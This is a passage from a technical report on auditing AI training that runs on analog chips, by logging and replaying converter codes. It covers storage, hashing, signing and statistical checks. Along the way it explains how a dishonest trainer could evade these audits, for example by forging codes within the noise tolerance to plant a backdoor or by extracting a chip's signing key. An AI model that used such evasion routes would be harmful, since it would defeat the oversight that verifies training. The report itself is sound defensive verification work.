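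Even a single flipped bit changes a block's hash. Cankaya's overview calls this an attribution problem, since a mismatch doesn't show whether cheating or a technical fault caused it. If the auditor accepts too many faults as innocent, a cheater can pass off tampering as another fault. A trainer and auditor would therefore need to agree in advance on how much redundancy the log needs and what happens when a block is unreadable.

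### Three ways to store the data

The trainer could keep the whole log, keep only a short buffer and save the segments the auditor chooses, or record only segments chosen in advance. The table assumes the auditor checks 1 percent of the billion-weight run.

| Policy | Storage | Old segments that the auditor can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 78 PB | All | Cost |
| Rolling buffer | 3.5 TB per chip, plus 780 TB for chosen segments | Only the chosen ones | The auditor must issue challenges throughout training |
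| Segments chosen in advance | 780 TB | Only the chosen ones | The trainer can cheat in all the others |

Keeping everything gives the auditor the most freedom. If the finished model turns out to have a backdoor, the auditor can search the records of the run for the cause. Cankaya's overview also points out that an auditor can re-examine old records with newer software, so a cheater has to worry about detection methods that don't exist yet.

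The trainer could delete the log after an agreed period. Network security has a precedent for this. According to Cankaya's overview, US government guidance required federal civilian agencies at the highest logging level to keep complete recordings of network traffic for 72 hours, until the government replaced that guidance in May 2026. A chip that produces 117 GB/s of codes would fill about 30 PB in 72 hours.

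**A rolling buffer** is much smaller because the trainer overwrites old codes unless the auditor asks for them. The buffer has to hold a complete segment and everything the chip produces while the trainer waits for the challenge:

buffer size = data rate × (segment length + waiting time)

At 117 GB/s, a 20-second segment and a 10-second wait require about 3.5 TB of storage per chip. The trainer also has to save a checkpoint at the start of each segment, but can delete it if the auditor doesn't choose that segment. If the auditor chooses the segment, the trainer needs some extra space to protect the codes while copying them to disk.

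The hardware still has to handle the full data rate. The chip would overwrite its 3.5 TB buffer 2,880 times a day, and flash memory typically lasts a few thousand rewrites, so SSDs of only that size could wear out within days. Ordinary computer memory doesn't have this problem, but 3.5 TB of it per chip would be expensive. Shorter segments and faster challenges would help.

For the frontier run in the previous section, a 30-second buffer would hold about 25 PB across the data center, compared with 6.5 ZB for the whole log. Each 20-second segment would take about 17 PB. Saving 300 of them, enough for a 95 percent chance of catching cheating that occurs in 1 percent of segments, would take about 5 EB. At $20 per terabyte, the disks would cost about $100 million instead of $130 billion. If the auditor replayed each segment soon after choosing it, the trainer could then delete it and would need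 even less space.

The disadvantage is that the auditor cannot check a segment once the trainer has overwritten it, because no data remains to compare with the published hash. A trainer who cheats also learns within seconds whether it has escaped detection. If it had to keep the log, it could be caught for as long as the auditor could ask for old segments.

The rolling buffer also needs a different protocol from ReplayAudit, which seals the whole run before choosing any steps. The trainer would have to commit to each segment separately, and the auditor could rank a segment only against earlier ones. If the beacon or the connection to the auditor failed, the trainer would have to pause or use a larger buffer, because skipping the challenge would give a dishonest trainer a reason to cause outages.

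Recording only segments chosen in advance avoids the need for a large buffer, but it fails if the trainer knows which ones were chosen. The trainer can then run those segments honestly and cheat in the rest. Each recorded segment will still replay perfectly, because the auditor starts from the checkpoint that the trainer supplies. Hashing the other segments doesn't help if the trainer knows that nobody will open them.

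Shavit makes a similar argument about snapshots of model weights. A trainer that knew when the chip would take a snapshot could replace the real weights with fake ones just beforehand. Shavit therefore proposes that the chip's firmware interrupt the work at random moments, copy the weights to the trainer's storage and save a hash for the inspector.

Random timing works well for weights because they are already in memory when the interrupt happens. Converter codes pass through the chip and disappear, so a recorder that starts at a random moment misses all the earlier codes. The trainer may also notice 117 GB/s of data going to storage and behave honestly until the recording stops. To keep the choice of segment secret until the segment ends, the recorder would have to save every segment temporarily in a rolling buffer.

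Another option is a recorder that the trainer can't observe. Baker and colleagues describe tamper-evident network taps that record random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips. They suggest sampling or real-time processing because a tap carrying 100 GB/s would fill a 1 TB drive in about ten seconds. A similar recorder for converter codes would need its own storage and a way to hide when it was recording.

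### The cost of hashing

All these policies except recording only pre-chosen segments require the trainer to hash every code. The example chip produces 117 GB/s, or about 940 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues cite a speed of 34 gigabits per second for one SHA-3 hashing circuit on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. They estimate that twelve of these circuits would use about 13 percent of an FPGA that costs around $4,000. The example chip would need 28 circuits, or about 30 percent of that FPGA.

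This would be harder on a general-purpose processor. *BLAKE3* (O'Connor, Aumasson and colleagues, 2020) presents a fast hash function that needs about 0.55 clock cycles per byte on one thread of a server processor. At 3 GHz, that is about 5.5 GB/s, so the example chip would need about 22 threads. In the paper's tests, speed rose almost in proportion to the number of threads up to 16, then leveled off because memory couldn't supply data any faster. One such server would therefore probably be slightly too slow to keep up with one analog chip.

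BLAKE3 is a good fit for a converter log because it splits its input into 1 KiB chunks and combines their hashes in a tree. Different circuits can hash different chunks at the same time, and the trainer can open part of a block without revealing the rest.

The energy needed for hashing is less certain. The lowest estimate comes from Bitcoin mining chips, which do almost nothing except hash. *Bitcoin Mining Update* (Zhao, 2025) lists machines that use 9.5 to 19 joules per trillion hashes. If each hash covered 64 bytes of codes, hashing 117 GB/s would take only 17 to 35 milliwatts. But mining chips generate nearly all their own inputs, while a log hasher would have to move 117 GB of new data every second.

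A small encryption circuit provides a more cautious comparison. *CryptoSRAM* (2025) reports that a dedicated circuit for the AES cipher processes 0.87 to 1.23 GB/s per watt, depending on its clock speed. At that efficiency, the example chip would need 95 to 135 watts. A purpose-built hasher could probably use much less, because encryption differs from hashing and this circuit was a comparison for microcontrollers rather than data-center hardware.

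In ReplayAudit, hashing the training state added at most 0.74 percent to the step time. Most of the total overhead came from the deterministic kernels. But the system hashed only tens of megabytes per step, compared with terabytes for the analog run.

Hashing the data costs far less than keeping it. At $20 per terabyte, a single chip that produces 117 GB/s would fill about $200,000 worth of disks per day, which is 50 times the price of the FPGA.

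### Keeping the log confidential

The salts stop outsiders from checking guesses about a block's contents against its hash. Even a 1 MB block needs a salt, because an idle tile might output only zeros, and anyone could recognize the unsalted hash of a block of zeros. ReplayAudit's design includes 256-bit salts, but the prototype used public salts, so it didn't hide its records.

Salts don't protect segments that the trainer opens. In ReplayAudit, the auditor sees the checkpoints, training batches and intermediate states needed for the replay. If an analog trainer keeps its weights in digital memory, opening one checkpoint reveals the entire model at that point. Keeping the weights inside the array doesn't hide them, because the auditor could estimate them from the inputs and converter codes by linear regression. Checking fewer segments therefore protects most of the training data but not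 the model.

One solution is to do the replay somewhere that neither side can take data out of. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes sending the full training transcript to a data center that both sides trust. Cankaya's overview avoids the need for shared trust in any one computer:

1. Network taps hash the traffic of the prover's AI servers, and only the hashes go to the verifier. The prover keeps the data itself.
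2. The verifier picks some hashes, and the prover copies the matching data into an isolated room inside its own facility.
3. At least three separate computers in the room check the hashes and replay the work. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last.
4. If the computers agree, a short result leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.

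Optical splitters copy every outgoing message to both sides. The prover can recompute the hashes from its own data and confirm that the verifier's devices sent nothing else.

This arrangement would suit a converter log in one respect, because the trainer could move terabytes of codes to a nearby room more easily than to another country. But it was designed for much smaller records. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need to keep at most about 1.3 EB of output per year, on disks costing around €22.5 million, which is less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center. One analog chip producing 117 GB/s would generate about 3.7 EB in a year.

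The overview is also mainly about inference. In a reply to a reader, Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on tests of finished models until training verification is ready. Network taps would miss most of the converter codes in any case, because those codes never leave the chip. The trainer's own equipment would have to hash them. The verifier would then know when the trainer committed to the codes, but not whether they came from the analog core, unless the chip itself signed them.

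## What does a matching replay prove, and what does it leave open?

A matching replay proves that the declared digital program produces the declared result from the committed converter codes. It doesn't prove that the analog core produced those codes from the declared weights and data. If the trainer had made up the codes before committing to them, the replay would still match.

### The exact claim

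Let P be the digital program, S₀ the starting checkpoint, D the training data and S_T the declared result. The trainer has published a commitment to the log. If the replay matches, the auditor knows that the trainer had a sequence of codes c when it published the commitment, and that:

P(S₀, D, c) = S_T

In an honest run, a second equation also holds for every analog multiplication k:

cₖ = code(Wₖxₖ + ξₖ)

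Here Wₖ is the declared weight matrix, xₖ the declared input, ξₖ the noise, and code(…) the codes that the ADCs output. The replay tests only the first equation.

A purely digital run has no converter outputs to record, so the program, starting state and data allow only one result. A matching replay therefore shows that the result is correct, however the trainer computed it. In an analog run, the same program, starting state and data can give a different result for each possible log of converter outputs.

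Exact matching still has an advantage, because earlier schemes that accepted approximate matches could be forged, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck*. But with a converter log, the trainer has room to cheat in the recorded codes instead of in the comparison. Unlike a false entry in a digital rounding log, a false code can change a value by a large amount.

The claim also covers only the segments that the auditor replays. Suppose a trainer swaps in different weights at step 5,000. Every later segment will replay correctly from the altered weights, so the auditor can detect the swap only by replaying the segment that contains it. According to Xia and colleagues, a successful audit shows that the checked intervals agree with the sealed records. It doesn't show that the whole history is correct, how much computing the provider did or how good the model is.

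The commitment must also cover everything the trainer declares. Xia and colleagues tested this by leaving items out of their records. Their checker missed a swapped model when the records left out the base model's identity, accepted data the provider hadn't committed to when they left out the batches, and accepted a forged checkpoint when they left out the checkpoints.

### Four logs that replay equally well

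The two-by-two example from the start of the report shows how little the replay restricts the codes. The weights are [[0.5, −0.25], [1.0, 0.75]], the input is (1, 2), the target is (0, 2), the learning rate is 0.1 and one LSB is 0.1. Each log below leads to different weights and passes the replay if the trainer commits to that log and declares the weights in the last column.

| Codes | Where they came from | New weights |
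|---|---|---|
| 1, 24 | An honest reading | [[0.49, −0.27], [0.96, 0.67]] |
| 0, 20 | The trainer made them up | [[0.5, −0.25], [1.0, 0.75]] |
| 5, 35 | The core received the input (2, 2) | [[0.45, −0.35], [0.85, 0.45]] |
| 10, 20 | The tile held the weights [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[0.4, −0.45], [1.0, 0.75]] |

In the second row, the made-up codes equal the target, so the replay gives a loss of zero and leaves the weights unchanged. With a 9-bit converter, all 262,144 possible pairs of codes would replay without a mismatch, and each would produce different new weights.

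The substitution in the third row passes replay only if the trainer sends the wrong input to the core and uses the declared input everywhere else. A trainer who trained on (2, 2) in both places and declared (1, 2) would fail, because the digital side also uses the input to compute the gradient. The trainer's real weights would be [[0.4, −0.35], [0.7, 0.45]], while the auditor would get the weights in the table. Replay can therefore expose a swap of the training data that reaches the digital side, but not one that affects only the core.

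### Accountable virtual machines

Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010) studied the general form of this problem in *Accountable Virtual Machines*. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. In their scenario, Alice relies on software running on Bob's machine. She can reach the machine only over the network, and she wants to know whether Bob has changed the software.

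Bob runs the software in a virtual machine, and a monitoring program logs all network messages and any other inputs that Alice couldn't reconstruct, such as keystrokes and clock readings. For inputs that can arrive at any moment, it also records the exact point in the software's execution at which they arrived. The log can leave out data read from the disk, because Alice has a copy of the original disk.

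As in the commitment protocol for converter logs, the entries form a hash chain. Each has a number sᵢ, a type tᵢ, contents cᵢ and a hash hᵢ:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ sᵢ ‖ tᵢ ‖ H(cᵢ))

H is the hash function and ‖ means concatenation. Bob's machine attaches a signed copy of the current hash to every message it sends. If Bob later rewrites the log, it will no longer match the signed hashes Alice has collected. To audit the machine, Alice checks the log against these hashes and replays it on her own copy of the software.

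Haeberlen and colleagues call Bob's machine correct if a reference machine can produce the same network output from the same starting state and network inputs. Otherwise, it is faulty. They give two guarantees:

- **Completeness:** if the machine is faulty, a full audit will report a fault and produce evidence that a third party can verify.
- **Accuracy:** if the machine is not faulty, no audit will report a fault, and no valid evidence against it can exist.

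If Alice checks only some segments, accuracy still holds, but she finds a fault only if it shows up in a segment she checks. Neither guarantee requires her to trust Bob's monitoring program.

The researchers applied this to the online game Counterstrike. They examined 26 cheats from internet forums and found that all of them had to be installed inside the virtual machine, so an audit would detect every one. They tried a few in real games, where the cheaters failed the audit and the honest players passed. Recording lowered the frame rate by 13 percent, from 158 to 137 frames per second, and produced 148 MB of compressed log per hour. The analog chip in the earlier example, at 117 GB/s, would produce that much data in about 1.3 milliseconds.

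Only four of the 26 cheats would be detectable in any implementation. One type gives a player unlimited ammunition. A correct copy of the game doesn't let a player fire after running out, so no inputs to it could produce the extra shots. The other 22 might escape detection if someone rebuilt them outside the virtual machine. For example, an automatic aiming program could run on another device and send false inputs through the USB port.

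Haeberlen and colleagues note that an audit can't verify inputs that don't come from the network, and that any behavior suitable inputs could produce counts as correct. Bob may therefore be able to record false local inputs that lead to the behavior he wants.

In analog training, the converter codes are local inputs, so by this definition a trainer's machine is faulty only if no codes could lead to the declared result. The analog case is worse in one way, because an analog chip can supply billions of inputs per second, while a game player supplies only a few. But unlike a keystroke, which has no correct value, a converter code should be close to a product that the auditor can calculate, so the auditor can test the core.

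Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that keyboards could sign each keystroke. An ADC could similarly sign its codes, but the signature would show only which device produced them. A genuine tile loaded with the wrong weights would still produce validly signed codes.

### What replay can and can't catch

The table assumes that the auditor replays the affected segment.

| Problem | Does replay catch it? | Reason |
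|---|---|---|
| Wrong optimizer setting, such as a higher learning rate | Yes | The recomputed weights differ |
| Skipped digital step, such as a weight update | Yes | The recomputed state differs |
| False report of the loss | Yes | The auditor recomputes the loss |
| Change to the log after the commitment | Yes | The hash no longer matches |
| Final model that doesn't follow from the log | Yes, if the weights are digital | The replay ends with different weights |
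| Declared data or weights that never entered the core | Not alone | The auditor takes the codes as given |
| Broken or badly calibrated tile | Not alone | The auditor takes the codes as given |
| Harmful data or a program bug that the trainer declared | No | The replay repeats the same steps |
| A second training run that the trainer kept secret | No | This run's log doesn't cover it |

Xia and colleagues have tested several of the digital checks. Their system rejected fine-tuning runs with altered learning rates or skipped updates in all nine audits, and it accepted an honest run in all 29 audits.

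Replaying a digital training run doesn't rule out harmful data either. Xia and colleagues exclude such data from their threat model if the provider openly committed to it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". An auditor who wants to rule out a backdoor must therefore examine the training data and program as well as replay the run.

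### How the answer depends on the core's share of the work

The core does most of the arithmetic in many analog designs because training consists mainly of matrix multiplication. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) counted the operations needed to train one layer of the language model BERT. Matrix multiplication accounted for 99.80 percent, normalization for 0.17 percent and element-by-element operations for 0.03 percent.

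Some of those products belong to attention and usually stay digital. But linear layers, which multiply their inputs by a weight matrix, account for over 90 percent of operations in a model with 30 billion weights, according to *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025). If linear layers account for exactly 90 percent, the forward pass, the backward pass and the gradient each take 30 percent of the total:

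| Design | Arithmetic in the core | Arithmetic the auditor recomputes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the loop | 30% | 70% |
| Digital weights with an analog multiplier, or mixed precision | 60% | 40% |
| In-memory pulses | 90% | 10% |

These percentages don't measure how much a false log could change the result. In the two-by-two example, the auditor recomputes the whole gradient and update, but the codes still determine the new weights.

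A match is also weaker evidence about the final model if the weights are stored in the array, because the auditor can reproduce the pulses but not their effects. Wu and colleagues' design skips checking each pulse to save time and energy, so the weights in the array could differ from the intended ones even if the replay matches perfectly.

In-memory training leaves even less to compare. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* explains that, in the simplest case, the digital side stores only a layer's inputs and errors. For a 512 × 512 layer and a batch of 100, that is roughly 1,000 values, compared with about 365,000 for mixed precision. If a chip digitized only the network's final output, a replay would cover little more than the loss.

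### Uses when nobody is cheating

A converter log is simpler to use when everyone trusts the trainer. The codes are then a genuine record of what the ADCs output, and engineers can use replay to find mistakes.

Debugging is the oldest use of replay. Haeberlen and colleagues note that researchers had studied it for more than two decades by 2010. Suppose the loss of an analog run jumps at step 12,000. If engineers rerun the step on the chip, the noise will be different and the jump may not happen again. With the log, they can repeat the original step as often as they like and look for the first value that went wrong. They can also use analysis tools that would be too slow to run during training.

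However, the log applies only to the run that produced it. If the engineers change the learning rate, the next weights will be different, and the later codes in the log will no longer match what the converters would output. To find out whether the change would have prevented the jump, they need the chip or a simulation of it.

Replay can also help locate hardware faults. Alpay and Başaran cite studies of large computer fleets in which about one core in a thousand gave wrong results without reporting an error. Repeating a calculation on the same core may not reveal the fault, because the core can make the same mistake every time. Replaying it on another machine would produce a mismatch, and the first mismatch would show which operation failed. If the replay matches, engineers can focus on the analog core, the program or the data. The labels on the codes can help them find faults in the analog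 core, since a column that always outputs the same code is probably faulty.

Finding accidental faults doesn't require a complete log. Haeberlen and colleagues observe in an earlier version of their paper that such faults tend to recur, so even a small sample is likely to show them. If a fault affects 5 percent of training steps, 60 random steps have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one faulty step. Recording 60 steps of the billion-weight run would take about 230 TB, compared with 78 PB for the complete log. The engineers can choose the steps in advance because recording a step doesn't make a broken chip less likely to fail on it. This would be unsafe with a dishonest trainer, who could cheat only on the unrecorded steps.

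A log can also help settle disputes. If a customer blames a cloud provider for a bad model, the provider can replay the customer's program with the recorded codes to show that it produces the same model. A match would rule out a mistake in the provider's digital hardware, but not in its analog core.

A published converter log would let other laboratories reproduce the digital part of an experiment without owning the chip. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar workflow for digital training. A scientist experiments freely, then publishes a full plan before any run that others should verify. During the run, the scientist commits to a checkpoint after each pass through the data, and a verifier repeats randomly chosen segments. Their verifier has to allow for small floating-point differences, whereas a converter log and reproducible digital software would allow an exact comparison.

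The log would be small for the networks researchers currently train on analog hardware. The handwritten-digit network of Nandakumar and colleagues, with 198,760 weights, would need about 760 readings per image on 512-row tiles. At one byte each, a pass through 60,000 images would produce about 46 MB, which a researcher could easily publish with the code.

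## How can the recorded values be checked against the analog core?

A replay takes the converter codes as given, so an auditor needs other evidence that they came from the declared weights and inputs. The auditor can recompute some products digitally, check many products at once with a random combination, rely on a chip that signs its own codes, or repeat measurements on real hardware. These checks can expose large or widespread falsification, but they cannot detect a false code that differs from the true one by less than the noise.

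### Recomputing products within a tolerance

A replay gives the auditor the inputs to each tile and, if the weights are digital, the weights too. The auditor can multiply the two and compare the result with the logged code. Even an accurately recorded code will differ slightly from this result, so the auditor needs to know how large a difference to allow.

Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues (2024), in *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit*, give the noise model behind IBM's simulator. In slightly simplified symbols, output i of a tile is:

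yᵢ = α · ADC[Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + σ_w ξᵢⱼ)(DAC(xⱼ) + σ_in ξⱼ) + σ_out ξᵢ]

Every ξ is a new random number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The three σ values set the size of the fluctuations in the weights, the noise on the inputs and the noise in the output circuits, and α is a digital scale factor. If the noise sources are small and independent, the variance of an honest error, before scaling by α, is about:

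σ² ≈ σ_w² Σⱼxⱼ² + σ_in² Σⱼwᵢⱼ² + σ_out² + LSB²/12

The last term comes from rounding. The first grows with the inputs, so the auditor should calculate a separate tolerance for each reading.

In the simulator's typical settings, σ_w is 0.01, σ_in is zero and σ_out is 0.04, on a scale where the largest weight and input are 1. The ADC divides the range from −10 to 10 into 254 steps, so one LSB is 0.079 and the output noise is about half an LSB. If a tile has 512 rows, with half of the inputs at zero and the rest spread evenly between −1 and 1, the weight fluctuations contribute about 1.2 LSB of noise and the total σ is 1.3 LSB.

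The tolerance is a multiple of σ. Normally distributed noise exceeds 4σ about once in 16,000 readings and 6σ about once in 500 million. An auditor who checks a million correctly recorded codes should therefore find about 63 beyond 4σ and almost certainly none beyond 6σ, which is 8 LSB in this example.

This assumes, unrealistically, that the tile holds exactly the declared weights. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes dynamic errors, such as read noise and drift, from programming noise, the error that remains after the chip has set a device's conductance. Programming noise stays the same from one reading to the next and is the main source of error on the HERMES chip. With programming noise included, Le Gallo and colleagues' simulated 512 × 512 tile had a total error of 13 percent one second after programming. For the inputs above and the simulation's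 weights, that error is about 3.8 LSB, which raises a 6σ tolerance to 23 LSB.

The auditor could narrow the tolerance by estimating the tile's actual weights from the logged inputs and codes. But if the trainer had loaded weights other than the declared ones, the auditor would mistake the substitution for a programming error. So the auditor would also have to limit how far the estimate could be from the declared weights.

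In the two-by-two example, the ideal codes are 0 and 25. With a tolerance of 4 LSB, the converter's actual codes, 1 and 24, pass, and all three false logs fail because each has a code at least 5 LSB from the ideal. But a trainer could log 3 and 22 and still pass. The new weights would be [[0.47, −0.31], [0.98, 0.71]] instead of [[0.49, −0.27], [0.96, 0.67]].

A trainer who picked each code from within the tolerance would have about 78 quadrillion choices to make in the billion-weight run, compared with about two million in the rounding log for ResNet-50. An auditor could detect a constant shift by averaging the errors, but might miss shifts that follow a secret pattern. Nobody appears to have tested whether a trainer could plant a backdoor this way.

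A full check also takes a lot of computation. For a layer with n inputs, m outputs and T tokens, the forward and backward products each take mnT multiplications. The replay already recomputes the gradient, so adding both products brings its matrix work up to that of digital training. Checking a sample of steps is much more practical. In the billion-weight run, computing all the products for 300 of the 20,000 steps takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 50 minutes on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second.

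Before relying on a tolerance, the auditor should test it on a log that is known to be false. *Kernel Contracts* recommends this approach for digital software, using a deliberately bad implementation that passes simple tests but breaks the specification. For an analog chip, the bad implementation could be a tile with slightly altered weights.

### Comparing distributions instead of single values

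An auditor can detect smaller changes by looking at many errors together. For example, if far more than 0.006 percent of the codes have errors beyond 4σ, something is wrong, even if no single error is large enough to prove it.

*IMMACULATE* uses this idea for digital language models. It aims to catch a provider that saves money by secretly running a smaller model or using lower precision. Ordinary floating-point differences prevent an exact comparison, so the audit measures how far the provider's values are from those of a reference model:

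1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model.
2. For each answer, the provider commits to the logits, the scores that the model uses to choose each token.
3. The auditor sends queries that look like any other user's and asks for a proof after receiving the answers.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model, making it follow the token choices in the original answer.
5. The provider proves how the distances between the committed and reference logits are distributed, without revealing the model.

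Step 4 is similar to replaying from a converter log. Without it, one different token could change the rest of the answer, and the later logits would no longer be comparable.

The researchers measured the distance on a scale from 0 to 1. For LLaMA3-70B, it exceeded 0.1 at 0.017 percent of token choices when the provider was honest. The share rose to 1.7 percent with 8-bit arithmetic and 11 percent when the provider substituted an 8-billion-parameter model. The per-answer test used thresholds with an estimated false-alarm rate below one in 100,000. Across the models and datasets, it caught 1.3 to 10.3 percent of the 8-bit answers and 42 to 99 percent of those from smaller models.

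Even a 1 percent detection rate is useful if the auditor checks enough answers. With 3,000 checks per day, the researchers reject a provider only if more than three answers are flagged. A provider that cheats on a tenth of its answers would exceed that limit on at least 30 percent of days, so it would almost certainly fail within a month. Recording and committing to the values reduced throughput by at most 1 percent. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as inference, but the provider needs them only for the sampled answers.

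*IMMACULATE* assumes the provider wants to save money, and it excludes attacks that cost more than honest work. Under this assumption, the provider's best strategy is to commit to the real logits. If it could produce fake logits closer to the reference within the same budget, it could use that method to answer the queries.

A trainer that wants to plant a backdoor may be willing to spend more. It could compute the correct products digitally and add noise with the expected distribution, so that the codes pass every test. If this noise is truly random, the model is still a plausible result of the declared training, and the trainer has lied only about the hardware. It is more dangerous if the trainer selects the noise to influence the model.

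### Checking many products at once

The auditor can save most of the computation with Freivalds' algorithm, a randomized test for matrix products from 1977. Put the T input vectors in the columns of a matrix X and the recorded outputs in the columns of Y. The auditor picks a vector s whose T entries are each randomly +1 or −1, then compares:

Ys with W(Xs)

If Y = WX exactly, then Ys equals W(Xs). Computing Xs first makes this check take fewer operations than recomputing WX, because W then multiplies only one vector. Computing Xs takes nT operations, Ys takes mT, and multiplying W by Xs takes mn, for a total of mn + T(m + n) instead of mnT. If m, n and T are all 4,096, that is 50 million operations instead of 69 billion.

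*Maverick* (2026) points out that the algorithm saves nothing for a single matrix–vector product. The algorithm suits training when all the tokens in a batch use the same weights. The auditor can also apply it to the backward pass, using Wᵀ and the errors.

The actual saving depends on the hardware. *Kernel Contracts* reports that, on an H100, a check with ten random vectors took 8.1 percent as long as the matrix product for matrices of width 4,096, and 0.48 percent as long for width 32,768. Based on operation counts alone, the check would take 0.7 and 0.09 percent as long, but moving data limits the speed of these narrow multiplications. Processing the ten vectors one at a time instead of together raised the check's time to 55 percent of the product's at width 4,096.

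The auditor must choose s after the trainer has committed to the log. A trainer who knew s beforehand could make false codes cancel out, for example by raising two codes from the same output by 50 if their signs in s are opposite. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) draws its random vectors only after fixing the inputs and the claimed product. With a converter log, the public beacon that selects the segments could also generate s. The auditor still needs the weights, or a further proof about them, because a commitment alone isn't enough to compute W(Xs), as *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes.

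In exact arithmetic, any mismatch proves that the product is wrong. Analog noise makes the result statistical. If E is the matrix of errors, so that Y = WX + E, then:

Ys − W(Xs) = Es

Each entry of Es is the sum of T errors with random signs. If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the sum has variance Tσ² and standard deviation σ√T. For T = 4,096 and σ = 1 LSB, the standard deviation is 64 LSB per output.

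The table below compares different changes with this noise. It assumes that honest codes have a standard deviation of 32 LSB, so an unrelated code is typically wrong by about 45 LSB.

| What the trainer did | Typical size of an entry in Es | Does it stand out? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing dishonest | 64 LSB | – |
| Replaced every code with an unrelated one | 2,900 LSB | Yes |
| Replaced one code in 100 with an unrelated one | 300 LSB | Yes |
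| Moved every code by 1 LSB, up or down at random | 91 LSB | Only if the auditor knows the honest noise well |
| Moved a single code by 100 LSB | 119 LSB, for one output only | No |

A single false code would have to be wrong by 256 LSB, the full range of an 8-bit converter, to be detectable at four standard deviations. The check is therefore good at detecting widespread substitution but not small or isolated changes.

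Combining all the outputs makes the check more sensitive. With 4,096 outputs, the auditor can measure the variance of the noise to within about 2 percent, which in principle would reveal an additional error of about a quarter of an LSB per code. But the auditor would need to know the variance expected from an honest run equally well. Programming errors can triple σ and differ between chips, so they can mask smaller changes. If a tile's weights differed randomly from the declared ones by 5 percent, the outputs would also change by about 5 percent, well below the simulated error of 13 percent.

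If the chip scales each input vector differently, the auditor should first divide each input vector and its outputs by that vector's scale, so that one noisy token doesn't dominate the total. Clipped readings need separate treatment because they no longer follow Y = WX + E.

Some analog designs build a similar check into the array. *Error Detection and Correction Codes for Safe In-Memory Computations* (2024) describes extra columns that store the sum of the weights in each row. The output of these columns should equal the digital sum of the other columns' outputs, so a mismatch suggests a fault.

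*A New Class of Geometric Analog Error Correction Codes* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies codes that tolerate small errors everywhere but locate rare large ones, such as those from stuck devices. One of its examples shows how these codes can miss widespread errors. Twelve readings should all be 0, and the decoder tolerates errors of up to 1. If seven readings are 5 and the other five are 3, the decoder reports no faults, because every reading is within 1 of 4.

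A dishonest trainer could make up outputs and a checksum that agree with each other. These methods can help detect broken hardware during an honest run, but they can't replace a comparison with the declared weights.

### Signing the codes on the chip

A circuit beside the converters could hash the codes as they appear and sign the hash with a private key stored in the chip. Without that key, the trainer couldn't produce a valid signature for codes made up in software.

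A tile with the wrong inputs or weights would still produce validly signed codes, so the circuit should also hash the DAC inputs and every command that writes weights. The auditor can recompute these inputs and commands during the replay and compare their hashes. In the two-by-two example, this would expose both the trainer who sent (2, 2) to the core and the one who loaded different weights.

The trainer doesn't have to store the additional data, because the auditor recomputes it. But a square tile has as many inputs as outputs, so the amount of data to hash roughly doubles, before counting the write commands. The example chip would need about 56 hashing circuits instead of 28.

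Signing adds little overhead because one signature can cover a whole training step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposed circuit that verifies signatures with about 40,000 transistors, compared with 80 billion on an H100. A signing circuit would also have to protect its private key, but would probably still be small.

Nuclear test monitoring is a precedent for signed measurements between states that don't trust each other. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, from Sandia National Laboratories, recommends public-key authentication at all critical monitoring stations, which lets any country check a signature without being able to forge one. Some instruments for the monitoring network digitize up to 100 samples per second on each channel and then sign the data. The example analog chip produces 117 billion codes per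 second, so it needs far more hashing capacity.

AI chips already have some of the necessary parts. Ansari reports that the H100 has keys fused into it during manufacture, checks that its firmware is signed and can produce signed reports about its state. But this technology protects cloud customers, and Ansari concludes that making it resistant to governments with physical access still requires research and development. Intel's SGX, an older technology for protecting software on ordinary processors, suffered repeated attacks that exploited side effects such as timing or that deliberately induced faults.

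Anyone who extracts a chip's private key can use it to sign anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies key extraction as the main security problem for chips that report their location, and warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. The same attack would let a trainer sign invented converter codes.

Rival states may also disagree about who should make the chip. The auditor's government may suspect that the manufacturer kept copies of the keys for the trainer, while the trainer's government may suspect that the signing circuit leaks secrets. Moving trust from the trainer to the chip only helps if both sides trust the same chip. The low-trust design that uses separate computers for each side can't fully solve this, because those computers can check a signature but not what happened inside the chip.

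One proposal is to put a separate security processor and the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. For an analog chip, the monitor would have to be on the chip itself, because most codes never leave it. Even then, someone could add current to a column before the ADC reads it, and the chip would sign the resulting code as usual.

Ansari argues for hardware that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that makes it impossible. Inspectors could open a random sample of analog chips and look for modified wiring or converters. For a commercial audit, where both sides already trust the manufacturer, signing is probably the most practical check.

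### Repeating measurements

The auditor can also load the declared weights onto a chip, send it the logged inputs many times and compare the new codes with the recorded one. The recorded code doesn't need to match exactly, but it should look like another sample from the same distribution. This measures the noise directly, so the auditor doesn't need a noise model.

HERMES's accurate mode takes 520 nanoseconds per multiplication, so a tile could repeat 1,000 logged inputs 100 times each in about 52 milliseconds. Most of the time and effort would go into getting access to the hardware and loading the weights.

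How close the codes should be depends on what the auditor compares them with. These figures use the simulated tile from earlier, whose programming and other fixed errors account for about 3.5 LSB:

| The recorded code compared with | Typical honest difference |
|---|---|
| The average of many repeats on the same tile, before anything changes its weights | 1.3 LSB |
| The digital product of the declared weights and inputs | 3.8 LSB |
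| The average of many repeats on a sister chip | Up to about 5 LSB |

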